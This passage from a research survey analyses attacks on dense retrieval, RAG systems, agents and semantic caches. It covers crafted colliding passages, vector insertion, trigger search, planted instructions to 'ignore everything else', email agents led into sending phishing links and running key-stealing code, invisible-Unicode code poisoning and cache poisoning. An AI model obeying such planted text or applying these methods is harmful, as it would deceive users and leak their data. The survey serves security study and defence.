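| Arctic | Cosine | 51.4% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| E5 | Cosine | 42.6% | 70.4% | 9.5% |
| ANCE | Dot product | 29.2% | 61.0% | 12.9% |
| multi-qa-mpnet | Dot product | 24.7% | 55.6% | 5.7% |
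| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 17.0% | 45.0% | 3.4% |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 12.4% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| all-mpnet | Cosine | 5.0% | 26.5% | 0.5% |

For a single subject, ten passages among 8.8 million reached more than half of the unseen queries on six of the nine encoders. Pasting sample queries into the passage worked fairly well against one known query, but in this setting a single passage made that way reached only 16% of queries on Contriever and none on the other eight encoders.

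Some of this success might come from test queries that closely resemble the attacker's own. To check, Ben-Tov and Sharif measured success on the 30% of test queries least similar to any the attacker had. It fell from 64% to 57% for iPhones and from 72% to 59% for mortgages, so most of the effect remained.

Matching queries on any subject was much harder. Ben-Tov and Sharif summarise the results as 5% to 20% for most encoders, but only four of the nine fall in that range. Both versions of Contriever are far above it, and three encoders are below 4%. An average of the nine would be misleading, and so would results from Contriever alone, the only encoder that several earlier studies tested.

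### How much better could an attacker do?

A weak result could mean that the search failed to find a good text or that no text would have done well. To distinguish between these, Ben-Tov and Sharif simulated a "perfect" attack. Instead of searching for a text, they used the average of each group's query vectors and counted how often these averages reached the top ten.

With ten passages on one subject, GASLITE achieved most of the perfect attack's success on every encoder. A better token search would therefore add little, and the main limit is how the queries' vectors are spread out. For queries on any subject, GASLITE fell further short of the perfect attack on many encoders. Simulating the perfect attack takes little enough compute to try more passages, and its success kept rising up to 1,000 passages, only about 0.01% of the collection.

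A real attack can beat the simulated perfect attack. The simulation maximises average similarity, but dividing the queries differently could reach more of them, and an imperfect search can find a better vector by luck. For dot-product encoders, Ben-Tov and Sharif also had to assume a length for each simulated vector. They chose a length greater than that of 99% of genuine passage vectors, and GASLITE beat the simulation on Contriever-MS by producing even longer ones.

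### Hubs and the empty centre

Some stored items are close to many others even though nobody designed them to be. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) studied these hubs in *Hubs in Space*. Every item has k nearest neighbours, so an item appears on average in k other items' neighbour lists. In high-dimensional data, however, a few hubs appear in many lists while some other items appear in none. Criteo AI Lab's *On Nearest Neighbors and Hubs in High-Dimensional Data* attributes hubs to high dimension combined with some centrality in the data.

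Suppose each vector has 768 entries, and each entry independently follows a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance from a vector to the centre of the data is the sum of its 768 squared entries. This sum averages 768, with a standard deviation of about 39, so almost no vector is near the centre.

The squared distance between two vectors averages 1,536, twice the average from a vector to the centre, because both vectors vary. Its standard deviation is about 78. Two vectors would be as close to each other as either is to the centre only if their squared distance were almost ten standard deviations below average. A new vector placed at the empty centre would therefore be the nearest neighbour of practically every other vector.

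Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, prove a more general version for bell-curve data that varies more in some directions than in others. If λᵢ is the variance in direction i, the effective number of dimensions is

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i\lambda_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

This number equals 768 if the vectors vary equally in 768 directions and 1 if they vary in only one. Roughly, the centre outranks every stored vector if this number is large compared with the logarithm of the collection's size and no single direction dominates.

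The centre is also closer to a typical vector than other vectors usually are when closeness is measured by cosine. A vector pointing in the average direction has an average cosine of |m| with the others, while two vectors drawn at random average only |m|², which is smaller because |m| is less than 1.

But a search returns the best matches, not typical ones, and real embeddings cluster by topic. A question about mortgages has passages about mortgages nearby, and these can easily be closer to it than the centre of the whole collection is. When Li and colleagues tested BGE encoders, the overall centre was often the nearest neighbour in small collections but not in larger ones. The centres of clusters of about 100 vectors were still the nearest neighbour by cosine in more than 74% of cases, for collections of up to 100,000 vectors.

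### Inserting vectors instead of texts

Li and colleagues turned this into what they call the Black-Hole Attack. The attacker adds vectors equal to about 1% of the collection and attaches harmful content to them. When all the vectors sat near one overall centre, they filled about 30% of the places in top-ten results. When the attacker spread them over the centres of more than 3,000 clusters, the paper's summary figure is about 80%, but the detailed results reach that level only on HotpotQA, a collection for questions that require facts from several documents. These are the ranges for three encoders with an exact search:

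| Collection | Top-ten places filled | Queries with at least one inserted vector in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 68–77% | 90–94% |
| Natural Questions | 47–58% | 70–80% |
| MS MARCO | 30–55% | 46–72% |

One check, which varied how many stored vectors the clustering program used to work out each centre, shows that the position of the inserted vectors matters, not just their number. With only one stored vector per centre, each centre is just a copy of that vector, and the inserted vectors filled less than 2% of the places.

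One percent of a collection is also a lot of vectors, about 88,000 for MS MARCO, compared with GASLITE's 100 texts. Using a tenth as many cut the share of top-ten places that Li and colleagues' attack filled on Contriever from 55% to 15%. Even the full 88,000 reached only 72% of queries on that encoder, while GASLITE's 100 texts reached 94%. This is probably because Li and colleagues compared vectors by cosine, so a long vector had no advantage, and because they aimed at the centres of stored passages, whereas GASLITE aims at the centres of queries.

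Their results support the second explanation. In another version of the attack, they calculated the centres from public search queries rather than from the target collection's vectors. This version worked better on six of 14 collections. It did poorly on four collections where queries and stored texts look alike, such as Quora, where both are questions.

All of this requires more access than writing a text does. Someone who posts a comment or edits a web page can't choose its vector, because the system computes that from the words. To insert a vector directly, an attacker needs write access to the database, which an employee or an intruder might have. The attacker could also publish a dataset with precomputed embeddings for others to load. Li and colleagues tampered with copies of three such public datasets, and the inserted vectors filled 71% to 76% of top-ten places. This fails if the user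 recomputes the embeddings from the text.

An attacker who can submit only text could try to write passages that match all the centres, but at GASLITE's 55 minutes per passage, 88,000 passages would take one graphics card about nine years. The Black-Hole results are therefore a poor guide to what an outsider can do, but they matter to anyone who accepts vectors from other people.

### Crafted hubs in image and audio search

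An attacker can adjust an image much more finely than a text, because each pixel can change by a tiny amount. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) used this in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* to attack systems that find pictures from written captions. They averaged the vectors of 100 random captions, then slightly altered an ordinary image until its vector was close to that average.

The test used ImageBind, an encoder that places images, text and sound in the same space. Among 5,000 images, the altered one ranked first for an average of 21,136 out of 25,000 captions, while the strongest natural hub in the collection ranked first for 102.

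One altered image could match many captions because even correct images have low similarity to their captions. In ImageBind, images and their correct captions have an average cosine of only 0.311, because the encoder places images and texts in somewhat separate regions. The average caption vector has a cosine of 0.454 with individual captions. The altered image scored lower, at 0.392, but was still closer to a typical caption than the correct image was.

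That advantage mostly disappears when the query is also an image. In a test with bird photographs, the altered image ranked first for only 5.5% of queries, although it reached the top ten for 87.7%. The collection had only 200 images, so reaching the top ten was much easier than it would be among millions of passages. Searching for sounds with written captions was more like the original test, and with ImageBind an altered recording ranked first for 52% of captions.

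Zhang and colleagues also restricted hubs to one subject by grouping similar captions and targeting one group at a time. The altered image ranked first for every caption in its group but for only 8.6% of captions overall. Such an image is harder to notice than one that appears in results on every subject, which matters for tools like *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026), an open-source scanner that looks for hubs in stored vectors.

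### Why some encoders are easier to attack

Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest three reasons for the large differences in their results: query diversity, the use of dot products, and anisotropy. They present these as correlations and leave causation to later work.

The evidence is strongest for the effect of query diversity, because results can be compared within the same encoder. On E5, ten passages reached 70% of queries about one subject, while 100 passages reached only 10% of queries on unrestricted subjects. All nine encoders show the same pattern. It is also expected mathematically, because a text's average cosine with a set of queries cannot exceed the length of their average vector, and that vector is shorter when the queries are more varied.

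Dot-product scoring can help an attacker because it rewards long vectors. The GASLITE attack produced unusually long vectors for Contriever, and it worked better on encoders where it could do this.

But the gap between the two kinds of encoder depends heavily on Contriever. With one passage on one subject, the attack reached an average of 63% of queries on the four dot-product encoders and 26% on the five cosine encoders. Two of the dot-product encoders are versions of Contriever, and without them the dot-product average drops to 27%. Using dot products therefore makes an encoder easy to attack only if the attacker can also make the vectors much longer. ANCE may prevent this because its last step, layer normalisation, rescales the entries of each vector and leaves little room for differences in length. Ben-Tov and Sharif don't know what limits the length in multi-qa-mpnet.

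For anisotropy, there is a plausible mechanism. Subtracting the mean vector, as described earlier, turns a typical score s into (s − |m|²) / (1 − |m|²). A text at the centre has an average score of |m|, which this formula turns into

$$\frac{|m|-|m|^2}{1-|m|^2}=\frac{|m|}{1+|m|}$$

A genuine passage has to beat this corrected score to outrank the crafted text. With the mean lengths that Ren and colleagues measured, the score is 0.16 for MiniLM and 0.46 for e5-large-instruct. A text at the centre is therefore harder to outrank in e5-large-instruct, the more crowded encoder. This assumes that queries and passages have the same mean, and the comparison could change if genuine matches have higher corrected scores in one encoder than in the other.

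The measurements only loosely fit the idea that crowded vectors make an encoder easier to attack. Among the five cosine encoders, E5 was much easier to attack than MiniLM and all-mpnet, which give unrelated texts scores near 0. But Arctic was the easiest of the five, although unrelated statements and queries had an average cosine of only 0.166 under it, compared with 0.397 under GTR-T5. Arctic's developers also built it on E5, so the two easiest to attack may share a flaw unrelated to crowding. A better test would be to train the same encoder at several temperatures, which should change how crowded its vectors are, and attack each version.

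## Do colliding texts change what deployed RAG systems answer?

Colliding texts can change answers, but they reach the search results more often than they change an answer. The language model that writes the answer may not use the attacker's passage. When Ben-Tov and Sharif tested their crafted passages on a popular chat application, the search returned at least one of the passages for 65% of questions, but only 35% of the answers changed in the way the researchers wanted.

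*PoisonedRAG* (2024) is usually cited for this gap because its attack handles retrieval and the answer separately. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, has a language model write a short passage supporting that answer, and puts the question in front of the passage. The question gets the text retrieved, and the passage supplies the false answer. The attack produced the chosen answer for 97% of the target questions, using five such texts per question among 2,681,468 genuine ones.

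The system passed five passages to the language model, so the planted texts could fill all five places and leave no other passage to contradict them. Chang and colleagues used the same method but planted only one text per question, and they got the false answer 58% of the time. They also used a different language model, so the number of texts may not explain the whole difference.

A passage that repeats a question and answers it wrongly is hardly an embedding collision, because it is about the question and a good encoder should place it nearby. A better encoder could keep a true collision out of the results, but it would still return this kind of passage. Many attacks on RAG systems combine collisions with false but relevant text, which makes it hard to tell how much of their success comes from weaknesses in the encoder.

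### An attack that needs only an embedding service

The attacker first has to get a text into the collection. The attack fails if only trusted staff can add documents, or if a moderator deletes the text before anyone searches for it.

The text then has to match a query. Chang and colleagues divide it into a trigger and a payload. The trigger comes first, is usually ten tokens long, and only has to get the text retrieved. The payload contains whatever the attacker wants the language model to act on, such as an instruction to send a file. The attacker has to know or guess the query, but needs access only to the encoder's output.

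To find the trigger, the search stores a probability for every token at every position, and all tokens start out equally likely. It then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a large batch of random triggers using these probabilities.
2. Put each trigger in front of the payload, embed the result and compute its cosine with the query.
3. Keep the best-scoring triggers and count how often each token occurs at each position.
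4. Move the probabilities towards those counts.

If p(v) is the current probability of token v at some position, and p̂(v) is its share of that position among the best triggers, the new probability is

$$p_{\text{new}}(v)=(1-\alpha)\,p(v)+\alpha\,\hat p(v)$$

where α sets the size of the step. Suppose a token has a probability of 1% but fills 5% of the places among the best triggers. With an α of 0.5, its probability rises to 3%. Useful tokens become more common with each round.

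Chang and colleagues prove that this search is efficient if each token adds a separate amount to the similarity. Real encoders only roughly behave this way, since tokens affect one another. To test the assumption, the team scattered the trigger's tokens at random through the text. The text still reached the top five at least 80% of the time on five of eight encoders, but the rate fell to 22% on Contriever and 6% on OpenAI's encoder.

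A full search embeds up to 150,000 texts per query, which costs $0.21 with OpenAI's encoder and up to $0.76 with Alibaba's. With three encoders that anyone can download, the search took 1.6 to 7.6 minutes on one data-centre graphics card. Attackers may not have to write their own search, because *TROPT* (2026), an open-source toolkit for optimising text, includes two other attacks that need only an encoder's output vectors.

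Chang and colleagues' near-100% retrieval rate across 11 collections and 8 encoders comes from two experiments. In the first, they attacked all 11 collections using one encoder, a small GTE model. The crafted text reached the top five nearly every time on most collections. MS MARCO and ArguAna, a collection of arguments, were harder, and the rate there typically passed 80% only when the trigger had about 15 tokens. In the second, they attacked eight encoders on a single collection of finance questions. The rate was 90% for OpenAI's encoder and 100% for the other seven. The experiments don't show how well the attack would work against OpenAI's encoder on MS MARCO, where genuine passages are harder to outrank.

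### Competition from genuine passages

The size of the collection made no visible difference to Chang and colleagues' results. Success depended on the score of the fifth-best genuine passage, which the attack had to beat. On MS MARCO, this score averaged 0.75 for queries where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. Obscure subjects with only one or two relevant passages are therefore easier targets than questions that several genuine passages already answer well.

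A crafted text can still rank highly against strong competition. Ben-Tov and Sharif added 200 passages promoting real phone brands to MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages, then tried to promote a brand they had invented. Ten copies of its advertisement never reached the top ten. When they added triggers made from a sample of similar queries, the brand appeared in the top ten for 76.2% of unseen queries, about as often as the iPhone. Xian, Wang and colleagues also found medical question-answering systems vulnerable to poisoning across 225 combinations of collection, retriever, query and planted information (*On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, 2025).

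The encoder can matter more than the collection. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) used the encoders' weights to craft 50 passages aimed at Natural Questions queries on any subject. At least one passage reached the top 20 for 94.8% of unseen queries on Contriever, 21.2% on BGE-M3, 5.2% on Qwen3 and 0.0% on a GTE encoder built from a language model. The attack was a version of HotFlip, a clearly weaker attack than GASLITE, so the low figures don't prove those encoders are safe.

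### Does a text made for one encoder work on another?

An attacker who doesn't know which encoder a system uses has to craft the text on a different one and hope it also works on the target. The evidence on whether this works looks contradictory. Gupta and colleagues' meaningless strings mostly failed on other encoders, and GASLITE's passages worked mainly on related ones. But in *SilentRetrieval* (2026), passages made for one retriever reached the top ten for an average of 64.7% of queries on five others, and changed 34% to 44% of the answers.

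Chang and colleagues tried triggers made for each of their eight encoders on the other seven. Averaged over all 56 pairs, the crafted text reached the top five 61% of the time. Success depended heavily on the encoder under attack, ranging from 60% to 100% on the four Qwen models but only 0% to 30% on OpenAI's. Triggers made for one Qwen model worked on the others 91% of the time on average, which Chang and colleagues emphasise, but triggers made for unrelated encoders also worked on the Qwen models 81% of the time. The rate for each pair is a multiple of ten, which suggests about ten queries per pair, so small differences mean little.

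Much of the disagreement probably comes from what the crafted texts contain. Gupta and colleagues' strings could not include the query's longer words. *SilentRetrieval*'s passages are supposed to preserve meaning, and the most common token in Chang and colleagues' finance triggers was "business". A word related to the subject should move a text towards the query under any competent encoder, but a meaningless fragment works only because of one model's weights.

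*Confundo* (2026), which fine-tunes a model to write poisoned texts, fits this explanation. When the model was trained against a single encoder, its texts worked mainly on that encoder, but training against three together produced texts that almost always reached the results of systems not used in training. One of those systems was BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the query and uses no embeddings, so colliding vectors can't explain the success there. An attacker who writes a text on the query's subject can therefore get it retrieved without knowing the encoder.

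### Chunking can cut the attack in half

Most RAG systems embed documents in chunks, so the encoder may never process the exact text that the attacker optimised. The trigger can end up in one chunk and the payload in the next. The search might then return the harmless, nonsensical trigger without the malicious payload.

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured the loss from chunking by dividing the similarity of a document's best chunk by that of the whole document. For PoisonedRAG's texts, the median ratio was 0.319 with 128-character chunks and roughly 0.7 with 512-character chunks. The 128-character test is severe because each chunk holds only about 20 words. Short emails with ten-token triggers would probably survive chunking better.

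Nie and colleagues then ran PoisonedRAG on a system with both chunking and a reranker. With GPT-4o answering Natural Questions, the attack's success rate fell from 88.2% to 13.3%. Their own attack builds a document from self-contained pieces, each containing the question's subject and the false answer, and optimises the text for several chunk sizes and for a reranker's score. It succeeded 92.2% of the time on the same system. When they optimised for retrieval alone, the rate was 14.2%, so PoisonedRAG evidently failed because it wasn't designed for this kind of pipeline.

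### What a reranker removes

A reranker doesn't compare vectors, so it can give a low score to a passage that was retrieved only because its vector is close to the question's. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, without chunking, on 500 Natural Questions queries with Llama3-8B writing the answers. They trained two rerankers on ordinary data without attack examples. They also attached the question to every candidate passage, so that a planted text gained no advantage from containing the question. The table shows how often the system gave the attacker's answer.

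| Attack | No reranker | MiniLM reranker | ELECTRA reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (planted instructions) | 67.2% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| PoisonedRAG, question pasted in | 72.6% | 34.8% | 31.6% |
| PoisonedRAG, wording optimised on the encoder | 44.2% | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Disinformation | 37.0% | 27.6% | 30.2% |

Reranking almost stopped planted instructions from working, because a command to ignore other sources doesn't look like an answer to the question. It weakened disinformation much less, because a reranker estimates whether a passage answers the question, and a false passage can do that as well as a true one. The attack became effective again when Yang and colleagues had a language model write encyclopedia-style passages that stated the false answer directly, and then changed about 1% of the characters to raise the reranker's score.

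*SilentRetrieval* reports a smaller benefit. Adding a reranker reduced the share of changed answers from 57.5% to 46.8%, and combining it with keyword search reduced it to 41.5%. Its passages probably read more like genuine answers. Yang and colleagues also attached the question to every passage, which this test may not have done. Chang and colleagues did not test their triggers against rerankers or keyword search, so their near-100% figures apply only to systems that rank by embeddings alone.

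The third row of the table shows that optimising for similarity can weaken an attack. Without a reranker, the optimised version of PoisonedRAG produced the false answer far less often than the version with the pasted question, but it also left fewer correct answers (3.6% against 8.8%). With the optimised version, the language model must have given neither answer in about half the cases. The optimised text evidently reached the prompt and displaced the correct information, but was less effective at getting the model to repeat the false answer.

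### From the prompt to the answer

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) studied this last step separately by editing passages after the search had returned them. The system gave a small Llama model three passages and told it to answer only from those. Some edits changed a name or a number, and others inserted a "not". The table shows what happened to answers that had been correct before the edits, and how often an answer in any run contained the false value.

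| Passages falsified, out of three | Correct answers lost | Answers containing the false value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% |

Many of the lost answers were refusals. As more of the passages became false, the model more often replied that it did not have enough information. The study used only 37 different questions and one model, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, the model lost the right answer much more often than it repeated the attacker's. A single success rate can mislead because it does not separate these two outcomes.

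Fasolino also gave the model three true passages on unrelated subjects. The model declined to answer every time, although it had answered 83.7% of the questions correctly with no passages. Crafted texts may therefore do damage without containing a believable lie, because a system with such strict instructions might stop answering if meaningless passages take every passage slot in the prompt.

Attackers can also plant an instruction instead of a false fact, which is called indirect prompt injection. Chang and colleagues planted one text per query that contained an instruction to ignore everything else and reply "Yes". They tested a dozen models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Vicuna families on 11 collections. They conclude that nearly any language model can be reliably hijacked once the text is in the prompt, but their success rate ranged from 10% to 100% and averaged about 65% across all combinations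 of model and collection. Models trained to follow instructions were generally easier to control. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may respond differently.

### The OpenWebUI test

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested the whole process, from document collection to answer, on the chat application OpenWebUI, which lets people chat with a language model about their own documents. They kept its default settings, which use the MiniLM encoder and give the language model the top three passages, and chose GPT-4o-mini to write the answers. They uploaded the seven Harry Potter books and hid ten GASLITE passages at random places in the first one. Each passage contained a negative description of Harry Potter.

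For this test, the researchers reused ten passages they had crafted earlier from real search queries about Harry Potter, without knowing the questions or how the application would split the books. The application often put a crafted passage in the same chunk as part of the story. The researchers then asked it 20 questions, written by GPT-4, about how characters in the books see Harry.

| Text added to the books | A planted passage in the top three | Answer negative about Harry |
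|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0% |
| The negative description alone | 5% | 0% |
| The description with GASLITE triggers | 65% | 35% |

The comparison with the plain description is the best evidence here that the trigger made the difference. Both texts contained the same message, but the one without a trigger reached the language model for only one question in 20. With triggers, planted passages reached the model for 13 questions. Seven of those answers turned negative, and the other six did not change as intended.

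With only 20 questions, the true retrieval rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. The test also favored the attacker because it used the same encoder and subject that the passages had been made for. The passages probably faced less competition too, since seven novels yield far fewer chunks than MS MARCO has passages. The test shows that crafted passages can work in software people use, but the researchers ran OpenWebUI themselves and put the passages into their own documents, so it doesn't show that anyone has attacked an OpenWebUI user this way.

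### Invisible characters in code

*RAG-PULL* (Stambolic, Dhar and Cavigelli, 2025) attacks programming assistants that look up example code. The method inserts invisible Unicode characters into questions or code. The text looks normal to a person, but an encoder that keeps these characters produces a different vector. The attack fails if the software removes them before encoding.

The attacker can alter the stored code, the user's question or both. Altering the code requires only a public repository that the assistant searches. Altering the question requires something like a website that offers to improve prompts and returns them with hidden characters added. In both cases, the attack tries different characters and positions and keeps those that improve the similarity scores, without using the encoder's weights.

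Altering only the code put the malicious snippet in the top five in at most 17.2% of cases, and never in the Java test. Stambolic and colleagues ran only a short search, so a longer one might do better. Altering only the question ranked the snippet first 99.6% of the time in the Java test, but for three of the six malicious snippets the top-five rate was below 5%. Altering the question moves it away from every genuine snippet at once, whereas an altered snippet must still outrank genuine code that matches the question well.

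When the attacker altered both texts, the snippet always reached the top three. An attacker can easily arrange this by filling both texts with the same invisible character, which makes their vectors alike. But the snippet did not always end up in the generated code. The table shows how often it did in the Java test and one of the Python tests.

| Snippets given to the language model | In the generated Java code | In the generated Python code |
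|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.7% | 98.4% |
| 3 | 26.4% | 51.2% |
| 5 | 8.8% | 48.8% |

The language model had no alternative when it was given a single snippet, but with five it could use genuine code that fitted the task better. Both malicious snippets were short commands to download and run a program, which rarely solve the user's problem. An attacker might do better by making a small malicious change to code that does solve it. Such a snippet would also rely less on invisible characters to be retrieved.

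### Agents that read email

An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to send email or run code, so a planted text can make it do more than give a wrong answer. Chang and colleagues tested this on one user's mailbox from the Enron collection, a public set of emails from a bankrupt energy company. They wrote ten questions the user might ask about common subjects and planted one malicious email for each. The table shows how often GPT-4o took the action the malicious email was written to cause.

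| Attacker's aim | Query pasted in | Optimised trigger | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a fixed answer | 14% | 2% | 16% |
| Put a phishing link in an outgoing email | 38% | 66% | 84% |
| Send a phishing link to all contacts | 99% | 92% | 98% |
| Run code that steals login keys, one agent | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Run code that steals login keys, team of agents | 56% | 72% | 80% |

The optimised trigger helped most in the second row, where the email with the trigger always reached the top five but the one with the pasted query did so only 56% of the time. Agents often rewrite a user's question before searching, which weakens an attack that copies the original wording. For the other four aims, the email with the pasted query reached the top five every time, so those successes don't depend on an embedding collision. An attacker could have achieved most of them with an email that repeated the question.

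After retrieval, the outcome depended heavily on the agent's design. A single GPT-4o agent almost never ran the malicious code, but a team of agents often did. Chang and colleagues suggest this is because the agent running the code received it from a teammate and never saw the suspicious email. GPT-4o-mini also ran the code more often in a team, but it did so less often with the optimised trigger (42%) than with the pasted query (56%). The test used few questions, all from one mailbox, so the methods could easily rank differently on another set.

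### Planted memories and tool descriptions

Some agents store records of past tasks and search them by embedding when a new task arrives. Gupta and colleagues describe AgentPoison, an attack that plants false examples in this memory and uses optimised triggers to get the agent to retrieve them. Yang and colleagues explain that the trigger words have to appear in the user's request. The attack is hard to notice because requests without them work normally, but the attacker needs a way to get them into a request. Planted memories could also outlast the conversation in which the attacker added them, since an agent may retrieve the same record for many later tasks.

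An agent can also use embeddings to choose between tools, by comparing a request with each tool's description. An attacker who published a tool could try to write a description that matches many requests. The results above don't measure how well this would work. Gupta and colleagues' meaningless strings usually selected the same tool as the original request, but that test changed the requests, not the tool descriptions. In Chang and colleagues' phishing tests, the agent already had its email tool, and the planted text changed how the agent used it. Both results make an attack on tool selection plausible, but testing it directly would require planting a false description among genuine ones.

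### Incidents in real products

The best-known case outside the laboratory is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Chang and colleagues say a poisoned email could extract sensitive data without the user interacting with it directly, and they count EchoLeak among the incidents that confirm the threat of prompt injection.

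EchoLeak shows that a commercial assistant could act on instructions in an outsider's email. It is weaker evidence about crafted collisions, because an email can reach an assistant's prompt without an optimised trigger if it is recent or discusses the right subject. Its entry in the vulnerability register doesn't establish that criminals used the flaw. To attribute a real incident to a crafted collision, investigators would need the planted text and the encoder, and would have to show that the text ranked much lower without the trigger.

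## What goes wrong when "similar enough" is taken to mean "the same"?

In a RAG system, a language model processes the search results and may ignore a planted passage. Some systems have no such step and use one text in place of another when the similarity between them reaches a threshold. Semantic caches do this with questions, and duplicate removal does it with documents.

### How a semantic cache answers a question

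A semantic cache saves money by reusing old answers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, describe how GPTCache, a widely used open-source cache, handles a new question:

1. An encoder computes the question's vector.
2. The cache finds the five stored questions with the most similar vectors.
3. A second model scores the new question against each of the five.
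4. If the best score is at least 0.8, the user gets the answer stored with that question, and the language model never runs.
5. Otherwise the language model writes an answer, and the cache stores it with the new question.

Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba offer simpler caches that use the same encoder for steps 2 and 3. Most of the savings come from sharing a cache between users, because one person rarely asks the same thing twice. So a user may get an answer that the model wrote for someone else.

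### Moving the threshold

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot, "Is my deposit refundable if I cancel?" The table lists four questions the cache might already hold, with scores invented for illustration.

| Stored question | Score | Is its answer right for this customer? |
|---|---|---|
| "Is my deposit non-refundable if I cancel?" (answer: "No") | 0.96 | No |
| "Can I get my deposit back if I cancel?" (answer: "Yes") | 0.94 | Yes |
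| An attacker's crafted question (answer: a phishing link) | 0.90 | No |
| "Do I lose the money I put down if I pull out?" (answer: "You get it all back") | 0.86 | Yes |

Assume the cache holds only one of the four questions. At a threshold of 0.85, it would reuse the stored answer whichever question it held, and that answer would be wrong in two of the four cases. A threshold of 0.92 rejects the crafted question but also the loosely worded paraphrase, so the shop pays for an answer it already had. At 0.95, only the negated question still matches, and its answer is wrong. No threshold accepts the close paraphrase and rejects the negation, because the negation scores higher.

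The right threshold also depends on what mistakes cost. If each reused answer saves one cent and each wrong one costs a dollar in complaints (also invented figures), the cache loses money once more than 1% of its reused answers are wrong.

Real caches may struggle to meet that standard. In *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, Xin and Abouelseoud (2026) replayed about 210,000 requests from two public benchmarks, one of chatbot prompts and one of web searches. The table shows how many requests the cache answered and what share of those answers were wrong, calculated from the paper's figures.

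| Threshold | Chat prompts answered from the cache | Of these, wrong | Searches answered from the cache | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11% | 85.6% | 40% |
| 0.97 | 72.8% | 7% | 28.1% | 17% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% | 7% | 10.9% | 13% |

For chat prompts, raising the similarity threshold from 0.97 to 0.99 halved the savings without making the remaining answers more reliable. The true error rates are probably lower than these, because a human check found that the benchmarks' labels were unreliable for very similar questions. But some errors are easy to understand. Xin and Abouelseoud give the example of "How do I pause my subscription" and "How do I cancel my subscription", which score as highly similar but need different answers.

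### Is an embedding just a bad hash?

In *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Zhang and colleagues contrast encoders with cryptographic hashes to argue that such collisions are unavoidable. A cache looks up answers by a key, here the question's vector, and saves work only if nearby questions share a key. Loosening the matching to save more work therefore also makes collisions easier.

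They support this with a lower bound on the share of reused answers that are wrong:

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{hit})\ \ge\ 1-\frac{P(\text{right})}{h}$$

Here h is the probability that the cache reuses an answer, and P(right) is the probability that the stored answer would suit the question. If the stored answer would suit 30% of questions but the cache reuses it for 40%, at least a quarter of the reused answers are wrong.

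The bound is correct but proves little. If the cache reuses the answer for only 20% of questions, the right-hand side is negative, so the bound is consistent with a cache that makes no errors. The bound would also hold for a cache that chose answers by tossing a coin, so we can't learn anything specific about embeddings or attackers from it.

Some caches turn vectors into keys with a locality-sensitive hash, a kind of hash function designed to group similar inputs while separating different ones. *LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it by how likely two vectors are to share a key. That probability must be above p₁ if the vectors are closer together than a distance δ₁, and below a smaller value p₂ if they are farther apart than a larger distance δ₂.

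But δ₁ and δ₂ are distances between vectors, not between meanings. If an encoder places a crafted question close to an ordinary one, even a perfect locality-sensitive hash will usually give them the same key. The weakness comes from the encoder's mistakes, and a better encoder would reduce it.

A cache collision can be more dangerous than a hash collision in one respect. A second file with the same hash as a given file affects only that file, whereas a crafted question in a cache can also match many rewordings of its target, so the attacker needn't predict exactly what anyone will type. Wu and colleagues planted false answers for 20 questions and had a language model reword each question 20 times. When the attacker had pasted in the original question, an average of 95.7% of the rewordings also returned the false answer. The rate fell to 70.0% when the attacker had optimised the wording, probably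 because the optimised text fitted the original too closely.

### How CacheAttack plants an answer

Zhang and colleagues' attack, CacheAttack, makes a cache return an answer of the attacker's choosing to someone who asks an ordinary question. The attacker can't edit the cache, so the service's own language model has to write the malicious answer. The crafted prompt therefore has two parts: an instruction that produces the answer, and a suffix that moves the prompt's vector towards the victim's question. The attack proceeds in four steps:

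1. Using a public encoder, a gradient-based search swaps tokens in the suffix to raise the similarity, with a penalty for high perplexity. The suffix starts by telling the language model to disregard it, so that the model still follows the instruction.
2. The attacker tests the prompt on a local imitation of the cache and discards it if it doesn't match.
3. The attacker sends a successful prompt to the real service, which answers it and stores the answer.
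4. The attacker asks the victim's question and times the reply. A cached answer usually arrives faster, so the delay indicates whether the two collided.

In a slower version, the attacker tests every candidate on the real cache and has to wait for old entries to expire between attempts.

The main test used 50 ordinary questions and a threshold of 0.8. With the slower version, the cache returned the planted entry for 86.9% of them, and 81.1% of the replies carried out the malicious instruction. The figures for the faster version were 83.1% and 77.1%. The paper's headline hit rate of 86% also covers a related type of cache that reuses a language model's intermediate calculations. On commercial caches from Amazon and Microsoft, the two versions had hit rates between 78% and 88%.

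The headline figure comes from conditions that favoured the attacker. The cache used a small E5 encoder, and E5 models give high similarity scores even to unrelated texts. In Xin and Abouelseoud's test, a larger E5 model with the same threshold matched nearly every chat prompt. The attacker also practised on a BGE encoder, and attacks transferred better from BGE to E5 than between any other pair of different encoders that Zhang and colleagues tested. Hit rates were 79% to 87% between BGE and E5 and between MiniLM and GTE, but 50% to 60% for the other combinations.

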